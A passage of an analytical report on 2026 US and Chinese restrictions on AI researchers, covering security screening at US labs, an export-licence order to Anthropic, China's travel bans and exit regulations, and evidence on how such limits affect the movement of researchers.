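In October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an OpenAI conference room. OpenAI fired him. The company said it had used its own models to study the recorder and work out who had planted it (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). It also said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building. It had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

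Officials drew attention to his nationality. The Department of Justice began its headline with "Saudi National", and Attorney General Todd Blanche called the incident an attempted theft "by a Saudi national". OpenAI's statement, as Tucker quotes it, refers only to an "employee" and an "individual". This is weak evidence that OpenAI was not about to restrict foreign staff, since a company with such plans could have used the statement to prepare the public for them.

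Palmer Luckey, the head of the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia, repeated their argument that technology companies should focus on hiring US citizens, but neither man runs a frontier lab. According to the 2024 report on screening, Sequoia had been encouraging companies to vet their staff more, which is a milder request.

Two OpenAI employees told the Washington Post, as quoted by Slashdot, that the arrest led to tense conversations at the company about what it would mean for immigrant workers. One said staff had discussed on Slack whether the Trump administration might now put more pressure on OpenAI not to hire foreign nationals.

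The OpenAI employees' anonymous comments to a reporter are some of the best evidence about the company in the second half of 2026, even though they addressed a different question. The employees were describing conversations from that same week, in which colleagues talked about pressure that might increase. If OpenAI had already stopped hiring foreign nationals, or had cut off its researchers on visas from internal models, the employees would have had a much more immediate complaint to raise with the reporter.

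Four months after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI's staff were still discussing restrictions on foreign colleagues as a possibility. If the pessimistic post about visa holders dates from June, the couple of months in its prediction had also passed by then, though the prediction may only have been early.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The evidence on these companies comes mainly from questions that senators asked them before the order. In April 2026, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to nine companies about Chinese espionage. The committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

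The identical letters each contained nine questions to answer by May 20, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*. One question, about security for all staff, was how the company vets personnel, detects insider threats and monitors people in "privileged access roles", meaning jobs that let them do things on a computer system that ordinary users can't.

The senators also asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employed, how many had "direct or indirect privileged access to weights or weight-adjacent assets", and how that number had changed over time. They did not define "weight-adjacent assets", but the phrase could cover the code that runs a model or the systems that store it. A count of Chinese nationals would include green-card holders, whom the export rules leave out.

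The letters are good evidence of what Senators Grassley and Banks wanted to know, but they do not show what the companies were doing. The senators did not ask anyone to remove Chinese employees, and they also asked what help from Congress or the government would be useful.

The question about numbers may still have had some effect. To answer it, a company has to list its employees' citizenship alongside their access to the weights. Managers could use that list to exclude people quickly if the government demanded it. They might also find that far more people of every nationality have access to the weights than need it, and reduce the number. Any replies would be more useful than the press reports about these companies, because they would contain figures and show whether access for Chinese nationals had been falling before June.

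The 2024 report of stricter screening names Google, the parent company, so it is unclear how far the screening applied to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. A nationality limit based on the US definition of a foreign person would exclude British researchers in their own country. Nothing in the report suggests that Google imposed such a limit.

In its lawsuit against Xuechen Li, xAI said its background checks covered anyone who might see its confidential data. This account is firsthand but self-interested, because the company needed to persuade a judge that it had protected its secrets. xAI alleges that Li, an engineer from China, took its files. That would have given the company a motive to restrict Chinese staff, but it isn't evidence that the company did so.

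For Meta and Microsoft, the letters show only that the senators asked. Bloomberg described the June order as a possible precedent for Google and Meta, but that was a comment on what the government might do next and gives no information about how either company treats its foreign employees.

### Could a lab have restricted its staff without anyone noticing?

The Commerce Department doesn't publish is-informed letters, and a company may prefer not to announce that it has cut off some of its researchers. Officials can also apply pressure without a formal order. In August, the senators asked about model changes that officials request "formally or informally" while a company faces possible export controls. An official could make a similar request about staff by phone.

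A large restriction would still be hard to hide. Suppose a lab bars 200 employees from using its best models, and each has a 2% chance of telling a reporter within a month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 98%. For a restriction that affects five people, the chance is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 10%.

The 2% figure is invented, and employees don't decide independently, because a threat to fire leakers would frighten all of them at once. But the comparison shows why silence is informative in one case and barely informative in the other. Silence is also more informative at OpenAI than it would be at a company whose staff rarely talk to reporters. The Information reported on Altman's remarks and memo within about a day of the session with staff, and the Washington Post learned of the Slack discussion in the week of the arrest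 announcement. Reporters were already asking about foreign employees, so a researcher who had lost access could easily have found one to talk to.

OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have secretly barred most of its foreign researchers between June and October 2026, but it could have excluded a few people from one project. Labs may have to do this for Chinese nationals in some weapons-related tests, according to Just Security. A lab could also exclude foreigners without a written nationality rule by limiting a project to people with US security clearances, which the government gives almost exclusively to citizens.

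The table lists the reported measures, including the order to Anthropic for comparison. The last column rates the evidence that the measure existed.

| Developer | Measure | Kind of restriction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | License requirement for foreign staff to use Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Staff by nationality, and customers | Strong: Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's own statement |
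| OpenAI | Stricter screening of employees and candidates, 2024 | Personnel vetting; no reported nationality rule | Moderate: unnamed people working with the companies, through PYMNTS |
| OpenAI | Information tenting and other controls, 2025 | All staff | Moderate for the details, from unnamed people close to OpenAI; the company confirmed a wider investment in security, according to The Decoder |
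| OpenAI | Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Customers | Strong: announcement by OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Predicted loss of internal access for researchers on visas | Staff by nationality | Very weak: a prediction by an unidentified author |
| OpenAI | Departure of three researchers, autumn 2026 | All staff, based on conduct | Strong that they left; the reason is OpenAI's own account, reported by CBS News |
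| Google, including Google DeepMind | Stricter screening of employees and candidates, 2024 | Personnel vetting; no reported nationality rule | Moderate for Google, from the same unnamed people; unclear for Google DeepMind |
| xAI | Background checks on employees who might see confidential data | All staff with that access | Moderate: xAI's own claim in a lawsuit |
| Meta | None reported; senators asked about Chinese nationals in April 2026 | None shown | Strong that the senators asked, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee; no evidence of a restriction |
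| Microsoft | None reported; senators asked the same questions | None shown | The same as for Meta |

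## Does China restrict its own AI researchers in similar ways?

China restricts some of its leading AI researchers, mainly by controlling when they can leave the country. For example, an engineer at an AI company in Hangzhou may use its best model every day, yet need permission to attend a conference in Vancouver. By contrast, a US nationality limit could keep a Chinese engineer at a San Francisco lab from using her employer's best model, but it wouldn't stop her from traveling.

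Most information about these travel limits comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg or the Financial Times. In 2026 China also published two regulations that affect technical staff. The limits in these regulations are easier to check because the text is public.

### Advice, approvals and passports

In March 2025, Beijing reportedly "advised" AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. It was reportedly worried about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of talent. Executives could in principle ignore the advice, but doing so would probably be risky.

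Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that by May 2026, government agencies had begun requiring some people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before any trip abroad. The restrictions applied to people who did advanced AI work and whom the state considered strategically important. Such restrictions were new for private AI companies, but academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies had faced passport holds for years, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).

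Some employers also hold their employees' passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that top engineers and researchers were asked to hand over their passports to their companies, and traces these controls to DeepSeek. It is unclear how far DeepSeek was following government instructions. Companies have their own reasons to keep valuable engineers from meeting foreign recruiters.

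Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analyzed China's new exit rules, write that border officers enforce an exit ban on a public official only after a government authority has formally imposed it and notified them. Public officials' employers often keep their travel documents, but breaking an employer's rules about those documents is generally an internal matter, according to the lawyers. If the same is true at private companies, an engineer whose employer holds her passport can't travel abroad, even though she may not be under an exit ban. She would also have no government decision to appeal.

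China has extended its travel limits to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission for even brief trips abroad, according to InternetUA's *Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям зі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a September Bloomberg report. Officials reportedly planned to add more people to the list. The rule may be meant to ensure that executives return, since one who travels alone while his children stay in Beijing has a strong reason to come back.

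The Decoder, Fortune, The Next Web and InternetUA all relied on Bloomberg for the approval requirement, and Bloomberg relied on several unnamed sources, so the other outlets' reports don't independently confirm it. Bloomberg's two reports, published four months apart, are consistent with each other and describe a practice that China already used in its public sector, so the approval system probably exists. The number of people on the list is unknown.

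### The founders of Manus

China has also restricted people who had already moved abroad. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as market research without step-by-step instructions. In July 2025, the company announced that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore (Fortune, 2026). In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus and that the start-up would close its operations in China.

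In March 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), summoned two of Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign-investment rules and told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter.

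On April 27, the NDRC officially prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to undo it. According to Zhou (2026) in *The Meta-Manus deal*, this was probably the first publicly reported block of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under security-review rules that took effect in 2021. The agency's announcement was one line long and did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*.

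In August, the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban, and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore. If the plan went ahead, the ban would have lasted about five months. By then Manus was separating from Meta, and its managers and most of its former investors planned to buy it back for about $2 billion, according to Hoje Macau's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* reports that regulators had told Manus its operations would not suffer once the separation was complete.

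Beijing routinely bars people it may investigate from leaving the country, according to Fortune, so the ban on Xiao and Ji is not by itself evidence of a special policy for AI. But officials reportedly prepared to let the founders leave only when the sale was being reversed. Whatever its original purpose, the ban gave the founders a strong reason to help reverse the deal.

### What the 2026 regulations allow

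China's cabinet, the State Council, published its regulation on outbound investment, Order 837, on June 1, 2026, and it took effect a month later, according to Freshfields' *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026). The order forbids investors to use an overseas investment to transfer technology whose export China prohibits. CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* explains that "transfer" includes sending technical staff abroad, arranging for them to work there, and giving guidance or training across borders. Investors need authorization to transfer technology that is restricted but not prohibited, according to Charltons' *China’s 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations*.

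For example, a Shenzhen company might open a lab in Singapore and send three engineers to teach their new colleagues a restricted training method. The company would need authorization, even if the engineers took no files. But the rule applies to the investment, so it would not stop the same engineers from going to Singapore on vacation.

Order 841, on entering and leaving China, applies to individuals and took effect on September 15. Its Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". This ban has no fixed length, unlike the article's other exit bans, which last between six months and three years.

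Article 6 requires officials to tell the person in writing why they imposed the ban and how to challenge it. They can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an AI engineer might first learn of a ban at the airport.

The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mentioned "restrictive measures" but not the technology ban. China's internet regulator later said the rules were aimed at illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travelers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

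Specialists disagree about how far the technology ban reaches. Song and Guan write that it requires an actual violation, and that officials may not bar someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control organization, reads Article 4 more broadly in its note *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), as a clear legal basis for exit bans like the one at Manus even when nobody has broken an export-control rule.

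The technology clause supports Song and Guan, because it requires a violation. But that requirement may make little difference in practice, because the clause also covers "other regulations" and the departments that impose the ban decide for themselves whether a violation "may endanger" security. Human Rights Watch, in *China* (2026), objects that the decree gives officials more discretion to bar people arbitrarily.

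If Song and Guan are right, Order 841 does not authorize the approval system Bloomberg described, which applies to people because they are important, not because they broke a rule. The order also does not confirm that the system exists. Officials might rely on the older Exit and Entry Administration Law, which already allowed exit bans, or on informal pressure.

The order may still lead companies to adopt their own limits. Song and Guan advise technology firms to check what employees will share before they travel, and to carry out a review before anyone leaves for a foreign competitor. They warn that even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. A cautious manager might find it simpler to refuse a trip than to check what the employee will share.

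### The draft controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through a website, app or API. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

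The draft controls technologies, so it would affect employees mostly through the two regulations. If the final list restricts a training method, the Shenzhen company would probably need authorization before its engineers taught that method in Singapore. An engineer who passed it on without a license could face an exit ban under Article 4.

The effect on foreign staff inside China is harder to predict because it is unclear whether the draft has an equivalent of the US deemed-export rule. Such a rule would treat showing a listed technology to a Canadian colleague in Beijing as an export.

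### Whether China might close its models to foreigners

Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, so anyone can download and run them. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gioino in August that there were early signs that Chinese officials were debating whether to block foreign users from the most advanced models. He called this "scuttlebutt" and did not name an official or a proposal.

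Bresnick was concerned for American companies that build their software around Chinese models. A company would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but China could stop it from getting better ones.

The October draft suggests a more open approach, since it does not restrict remote access and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. That fits the summary in The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus*: "China will let its models travel, but not its companies." But once a licensing system exists, officials could refuse licenses for the strongest new models without writing another rule.

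On remote access, the draft is narrower than the June 12 letter, which covered foreign customers who only typed prompts.

### How the two approaches compare

The US deemed-export rule and China's Order 837 show that both governments worry about people transferring technology through what they know. But the June order kept foreigners from accessing a technology, while the Chinese measures mostly keep Chinese experts from leaving with it.

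| Measure | Who faces it | What it limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreign persons, including Anthropic's staff | Use of two models without a license | Official letter |
| Travel advice, March 2025 | Chinese AI executives | Trips to the United States, by advice only | Press reports |
| Travel approvals, reported from May 2026 | Leading staff at private AI companies, later some families | Travel abroad without permission | Unnamed sources, through Bloomberg |
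| Passport holding | Top engineers and researchers | Use of their own passports | Press reports of company practice |
| Manus exit ban, March 2026 | Two co-founders | Leaving China | Unnamed sources, through the Financial Times |
| Order 837 | Chinese companies investing abroad | Sending staff to transfer controlled technology | Published regulation |
| Order 841 | Chinese citizens who violate technology rules | Leaving China | Published regulation |
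| October draft | Exporters of 23 AI technologies | Exports of those technologies | Official draft |

The Chinese measures are harsher on individuals. A Canadian who lost access to Mythos 5 in June could still go home, visit her parents or take a job at another company. A researcher who needs permission to leave China has fewer choices, and his employer may be holding his passport.

In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* (Australian Institute of International Affairs), Alexander Yen, who studies Chinese foreign policy at Oxford, argues that Western governments could not conceivably go that far. He notes that a private-sector AI researcher in the West is ordinarily free to leave for a better job. US export law may limit the code that researcher takes abroad, but it does not restrict the travel.

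US and Chinese restrictions can also affect the same person. A Chinese citizen at a US lab could lose access to a model because of her nationality, and she might hesitate to visit her family in China after what happened to two founders who traveled there from Singapore to answer a summons. It is unknown whether Beijing would treat an ordinary employee of an American company the same way.

### Did either country respond to the other?

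Most of the Chinese measures came before the US order. The travel advice dates from 2025, and the Manus ban and the first reports of travel approvals came before June 2026. The State Council passed Order 837 in April. None of these can be a reaction to Lutnick's letter of June 12.

The State Council approved Order 841 on June 29, 17 days after the letter, and published it on July 31, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Seventeen days would be very little time to write a regulation that also covers travel warnings, visa fraud and immigration agents. Officials could have added the technology clause late, but there is no evidence that they did. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News links the rules partly to growing competition with the United States in AI, which had been going on for years.

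There is better evidence that China was reacting to an American company. Bloomberg's sources, as summarized by InternetUA, said officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus. The published accounts of the US order do not connect it to China's limits on its own researchers.

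## How much do US labs depend on foreign researchers, and do restrictions drive them away?

People born or educated abroad do much of the leading AI research in the United States, probably more than half. Past restrictions on Chinese scientists seem to have discouraged newcomers more than they drove out people who already had jobs. There appears to be no published evidence that the June order made anyone leave a lab.

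### Who the talent surveys count

The most widely quoted estimate is that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET looked at AI papers published between 2010 and 2021 by researchers at US institutions. It ranked the researchers by number of papers, by citations, and by h-index, which is high for people with many frequently cited papers. The top 100 on each list included 217 different people in total. Fifty were from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan.

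The 217 researchers were mostly senior academics. About 74 percent held university positions while they were publishing, and by September 2022 most of them were late in their careers or retired. A young engineer at Anthropic who trains models but publishes nothing would not be on the list, however important her work.

CSET counted people as foreign if their public profiles showed that they were born, went to high school or earned a degree outside the United States. That includes Americans who studied abroad and immigrants who have long been US citizens. CSET did not count people as foreign if their backgrounds were unclear, so the estimate could also be too low. CSET made no claims about anyone's immigration status.

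A second survey, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, covers younger researchers. MacroPolo randomly sampled 186 papers, with 867 authors, from those accepted at the December 2022 NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. It assigned each author to the country of their first university degree.

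VnExpress reported in *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* that 38 percent of authors working at US institutions had taken their first degree in China, up from 27 percent in 2019, and 37 percent had taken it in the United States. The margin of error is 7 percentage points, and wider for subgroups, so the one-point gap between the two countries is not meaningful. The finding that about 63 percent took their first degree outside the United States is much more reliable.

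MacroPolo calls some of these people "foreign nationals" based on where they went to college, which doesn't establish nationality. Brookings's *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but MacroPolo's method would count him as American because he went to college at Berkeley.

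### What the visa filings add

Visa records are a closer measure of legal status. The H-1B is a temporary visa for skilled workers with a job offer from a US employer, and its holders are foreign persons under the export rules unless they qualify for an exception, for example as refugees. *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, by EIG, a think tank that wants more skilled immigration, estimates that H-1B holders make up 4.3 percent of the US AI workforce. EIG estimated the share of approved H-1B job applications that were for AI work, applied it to the 85,000 visas available under the annual cap, and assumed that people stay for six years.

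That estimate is much lower than 70 percent partly because it leaves out naturalized citizens and green-card holders. It also covers all AI workers, not just leading researchers. The estimate depends on the total number of AI jobs in the United States, which is poorly known. EIG puts it between about 50,000 and 200,000.

H-1B holders are also only some of the foreign persons a lab might employ. Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019) describe several other routes in *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*. Recent graduates can work for up to three years on their student visas, multinationals can transfer staff from foreign offices, and people of "extraordinary ability" can get an O-1 visa. Arnold and colleagues provisionally estimated that 10,000 to 15,000 people with significant AI skills entered the work program for recent graduates each year, compared with several thousand through the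 H-1B.

Between January and March 2026, the Labor Department certified 59 H-1B applications from Anthropic, up from 10 in the same months of 2025, and 63 from OpenAI, up from 20. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) takes these numbers from a Business Insider analysis.

Not every certified application results in a new employee. An employer must get a job certified before it can petition for a visa, and not every certification leads to a visa, as the National Foundation for American Policy explains in *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026). Certifications can also cover people who have been promoted or are moving from another company. Both labs were also growing, so the rise in certifications doesn't show that foreign staff became a larger share of their employees.

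| Estimate | Whom it covers | Why it can't measure foreign persons at labs |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent (CSET) | 217 top authors, papers from 2010 to 2021 | Mostly academics; includes US citizens |
| 63 percent (MacroPolo, from the US share) | NeurIPS 2022 authors at US institutions with a foreign first degree | Uses place of study, not citizenship |
| 4.3 percent (EIG) | H-1B holders in the US AI workforce | Leaves out other visas; uncertain total |
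| 59 and 63 filings (Business Today) | Jobs certified for Anthropic and OpenAI, January to March 2026 | Counts applications, not employees |

The companies could work out from their personnel files how much they depend on foreign researchers, but Just Security notes that their figures are not public. Little public evidence is more specific than Katrina Mulligan's remark that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not citizens. An order like the June one would be a serious nuisance to a lab if 10 percent of its researchers were foreign persons, and could stop it from training its next model if 50 percent were.

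### The fall in researchers moving to the United States

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. About half of that fall came in the last year, when the number dropped by 80 percent.

The headline describes people moving in, but the chapter's section on mobility gives only net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. On that measure, the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Net flow can fall this far even if arrivals don't change. If 1,000 researchers arrive each year and departures rise from 675 to 974, net flow falls from 325 to 26. The published figures don't show how much of the fall came from fewer arrivals and how much from more departures.

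The data come from Zeki, a company that tracks 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, models or data. Its records may therefore not show when researchers move between China and the US. This makes the headline a poor guide to Chinese researchers, the group that most US restrictions target.

Zeki's data can also miss recent moves. Zeki relies on public career information and assumes that people who haven't updated their profiles still live where they did before, Stanford HAI explains in an appendix. If a third of moves in each direction were missing, the net flow would also be a third too small. Missing moves could therefore exaggerate the fall in 2025, but most moves would have to be missing to explain an 80 percent drop.

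Some of the fall may have little to do with US policy. India had the largest net outflow in 2025, at 16.9, but the scale on Stanford HAI's chart for India runs down to −350, which suggests that the country once lost far more people. MacroPolo found a similar change between 2019, when nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad, and 2022, when a fifth of them were working in India.

Even if the fall is as large as reported, the June order didn't cause it, because the data end in 2025.

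### The visa fee and the 18-day order

In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, mostly for workers coming from abroad. Applications for the next year's visas fell about 38 percent, from 343,981 to 211,600, according to Munis (2026), in *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*. The drop coincided with the new fee, which many small companies could not afford.

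Anthropic and OpenAI filed more applications despite the $100,000 fee for each new foreign worker, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft filed far fewer. Amazon sponsors thousands of workers, so the fee adds up quickly. Frontier labs want fewer people, at very high pay. For example, the engineer Xuechen Li received about $7 million for his xAI shares, and the fee would have been about 1.4 percent of that.

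On June 8, 2026, a federal judge in Boston ruled that the $100,000 fee was a tax Congress had not authorized, which could make hiring a researcher from abroad cheaper by that amount. The letter to Anthropic came four days later, and employers learned that the government might bar such researchers from using their employers' best models.

On July 24, an appeals court refused to suspend the judge's ruling against the $100,000 fee, Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Trump extended the fee order anyway, Pavithran reported in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*. The Department of Homeland Security also proposed a regulation that would set the fee at $103,265, according to the blog Bureaucracy Times in *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

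An engineer in Bangalore who turned down a job in San Francisco that summer could have done so because of the fee, the order, confusion about both, or a better offer at home. Visa statistics can't separate these reasons. Neither can the filings by Anthropic and OpenAI, which cover January to March, before the order. Filings from July onward would be more useful, though they would also reflect the court ruling.

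No published survey appears to cover whether the order made lab employees want to leave, and no news report appears to name anyone who left because of it. This isn't surprising, because the requirement lasted 18 days and a job search usually takes longer. A few foreign researchers may have started interviewing in London that June and stopped in July. People on work visas also can't easily quit, because their right to stay usually depends on a sponsor. Arnold and colleagues criticize the system for making it hard to change jobs.

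The June order could still have a delayed effect if people think the government might issue another. OpenAI employees evidently still had that possibility in mind in October, when they talked on Slack about pressure not to hire foreign nationals. But the arrest of a Saudi colleague had prompted that conversation, so it isn't clear evidence about the order either.

### What happened to scientists of Chinese descent

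The best evidence on restrictions comes from universities, where researchers have had several years to measure what happened.

The China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage and technology theft linked to China, ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Prosecutors also used it to charge university scientists, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding or appointments. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and his colleagues used the institutional addresses on scientific papers to track which scientists left the United States. Departures of US-based scientists of Chinese descent rose by about 75 percent after the program began, and by 2021 about two-thirds of those who left were going to China.

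Xie's team also surveyed about 1,300 professors of Chinese origin at US universities in the winter of 2021–22. *Caught in the Crossfire* reported that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried professors may have been more likely to answer, and far fewer may leave than have thought about it. But the sample would have to be very skewed for 72 percent of respondents to feel unsafe if most of these professors felt safe.

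The rise in departures is harder to interpret, because comparing the years before and after 2018 does not separate the effect of the China Initiative from other changes. China's universities were improving, and the pandemic closed borders in both countries. Even after China reopened in 2023, daily flights to and from the United States stayed below 30 percent of their earlier level, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Some of the Chinese engineers it interviewed said US customs officers had seized and searched their devices or those of people they knew. A scientist who returned to China in 2021 may have feared prosecution, grown tired of being questioned at the airport, or had no other way to visit her parents.

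*Building a Wall Around Science*, a study by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and two other economists, addresses part of this problem with a difference-in-differences design. This method compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose enrollment at US universities falls by 20 percent among Chinese students and by 5 percent among others. Factors that deterred everyone, such as higher tuition, should account for about 5 points of the Chinese decline, which leaves about 15 that are specific to Chinese students.

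One study found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend a US doctoral program, and those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay in the United States afterward. In both cases, they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country instead. This is better causal evidence than a simple rise in departures, but it measures the effect of US–China tension as a whole and can't isolate the effect of the China Initiative, which began late in the period.

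A rough calculation shows why the effect on newcomers matters more. According to an article quoted by CSET, 91 percent of Chinese students who earn AI doctorates in the United States are still there five years later. If 100 come, 91 stay. If 16 percent fewer come and those who do are 4 percent less likely to stay, 84 come and about 73 stay. The country loses about 18 researchers, and about 15 of them are people who would have stayed had they come. This calculation combines studies of different groups, so it is not a forecast.

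Restrictions can therefore do considerable damage before any lab notices that someone has resigned. The researchers it loses are applicants who never applied.

### The 2020 limits on Chinese graduate students

In May 2020, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they had ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which aims to put civilian research to military use. The ban exempted undergraduates and green-card holders. Georgetown researchers estimated that it could block 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year.

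That figure estimates how many people the rule might stop, not how many researchers the United States lost because of it. Some of those students would have gone home after their degrees, and others may have found a different route into the country. Entry numbers from 2020 and 2021 are little help in measuring the loss, because the pandemic kept almost everyone away.

The ban also differed from the June order because it judged people by their institutions as well as their citizenship, and it applied before they arrived. Wei, the invented Chinese engineer from earlier, might have been refused a student visa in 2020 because of where he earned his first degree. If he had already been working at a San Francisco lab on an H-1B visa, the ban would not have affected him, but the June order would have cut him off from the models he worked on.

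Eight months before the ban, Arnold and colleagues warned that visa restrictions and screening meant to prevent technology transfer were "causing serious harm" to the US AI sector. They based this assessment, which they called preliminary, on government data and conversations with people in the field. It is a reasonable expert judgment, but they had no comparison group for measuring the harm.

*Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of people with AI doctorates. Among those who had left the United States, one-third called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision. Other factors presumably mattered more to the remaining two-thirds. The survey does not show what share of all AI graduates left because of immigration rules, and it predates the 2026 order by six years.

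### Would lab employees react like professors?

Highly paid lab employees have more to lose by leaving the US than professors do. A computer science professor can find similar work in Singapore or Toronto, possibly with a better-funded laboratory. A researcher at OpenAI may own shares worth millions of dollars and use computing resources that only a few companies can offer, which probably makes her more willing to put up with an unpleasant political climate.

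Lab employees also face a different threat. University scientists feared that a mistake on a grant form could lead to a criminal charge, and the government could investigate them for years. Employees at a frontier lab don't usually apply for federal grants. Under the June order, Anthropic faced the penalties for breaking the rules, while its foreign staff stood to lose access to their tools.

A permanent loss of access could be worse for a lab researcher than the China Initiative was for most professors. A professor who gives up a grant can still teach and study something else, but an engineer whose job is to improve Mythos 5 has little left to do if she can't use it. Moving to her employer's London office wouldn't help, because the order covered foreign persons everywhere. She would have to join a company outside the reach of US export controls, or one that had not received a letter.

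A brief order, or general suspicion, would therefore probably drive away a smaller share of lab staff than of professors. A lasting ban could drive away a larger share, and quickly. This is a judgment based on what each group stands to lose, because nobody has studied lab employees the way Xie's team studied professors.

The effect on students should carry over to labs more directly. Labs hire many of their researchers from US doctoral programs. In 2017, 62 percent of doctoral students in computer science and related fields were neither citizens nor permanent residents, according to Arnold and colleagues. If fewer Chinese students start those programs in 2026, labs will have fewer graduates to choose from in about 2031, whatever they pay.

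Export rules can also discourage people from starting companies. Oschinski and colleagues report that many foreign-born inventors hesitate to start businesses that would contribute to US defense, because they don't know how the rules apply to them. Clearer guidance might keep some of these people without loosening any controls.

### China's offers

Just Security describes China as the main alternative for researchers who leave the United States. It says the Chinese government uses programs such as Qiming to recruit researchers, including leading foreign scientists with no ties to China. Xi Jinping wants China to have a competitive advantage in attracting talent by 2035.

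EIG reports that in August 2025 China's State Council encouraged companies to use shares and stock options to attract skilled AI workers. The government has also announced a new visa for foreign graduates in science and engineering. The stock offers address one of the main reasons to stay at an American lab, the chance to become rich.

It isn't known how many employees of frontier labs have accepted such offers. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, applied to a talent program in Shanghai, but he did so to build a company with Google's technology, not to escape a visa rule. China's growing industry would attract some people even if the United States lifted every restriction. MacroPolo found that 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, and that more of them were working in China.

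China's own controls on researchers make its job offers less attractive. A researcher who leaves San Francisco because she might lose access to a model could have her passport held by her new employer in Hangzhou. That may be one reason the Chinese students in Flynn and Glennon's study were more likely to choose another English-speaking country. Britain and Canada may gain more from US restrictions than China does.

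### When security might justify the loss

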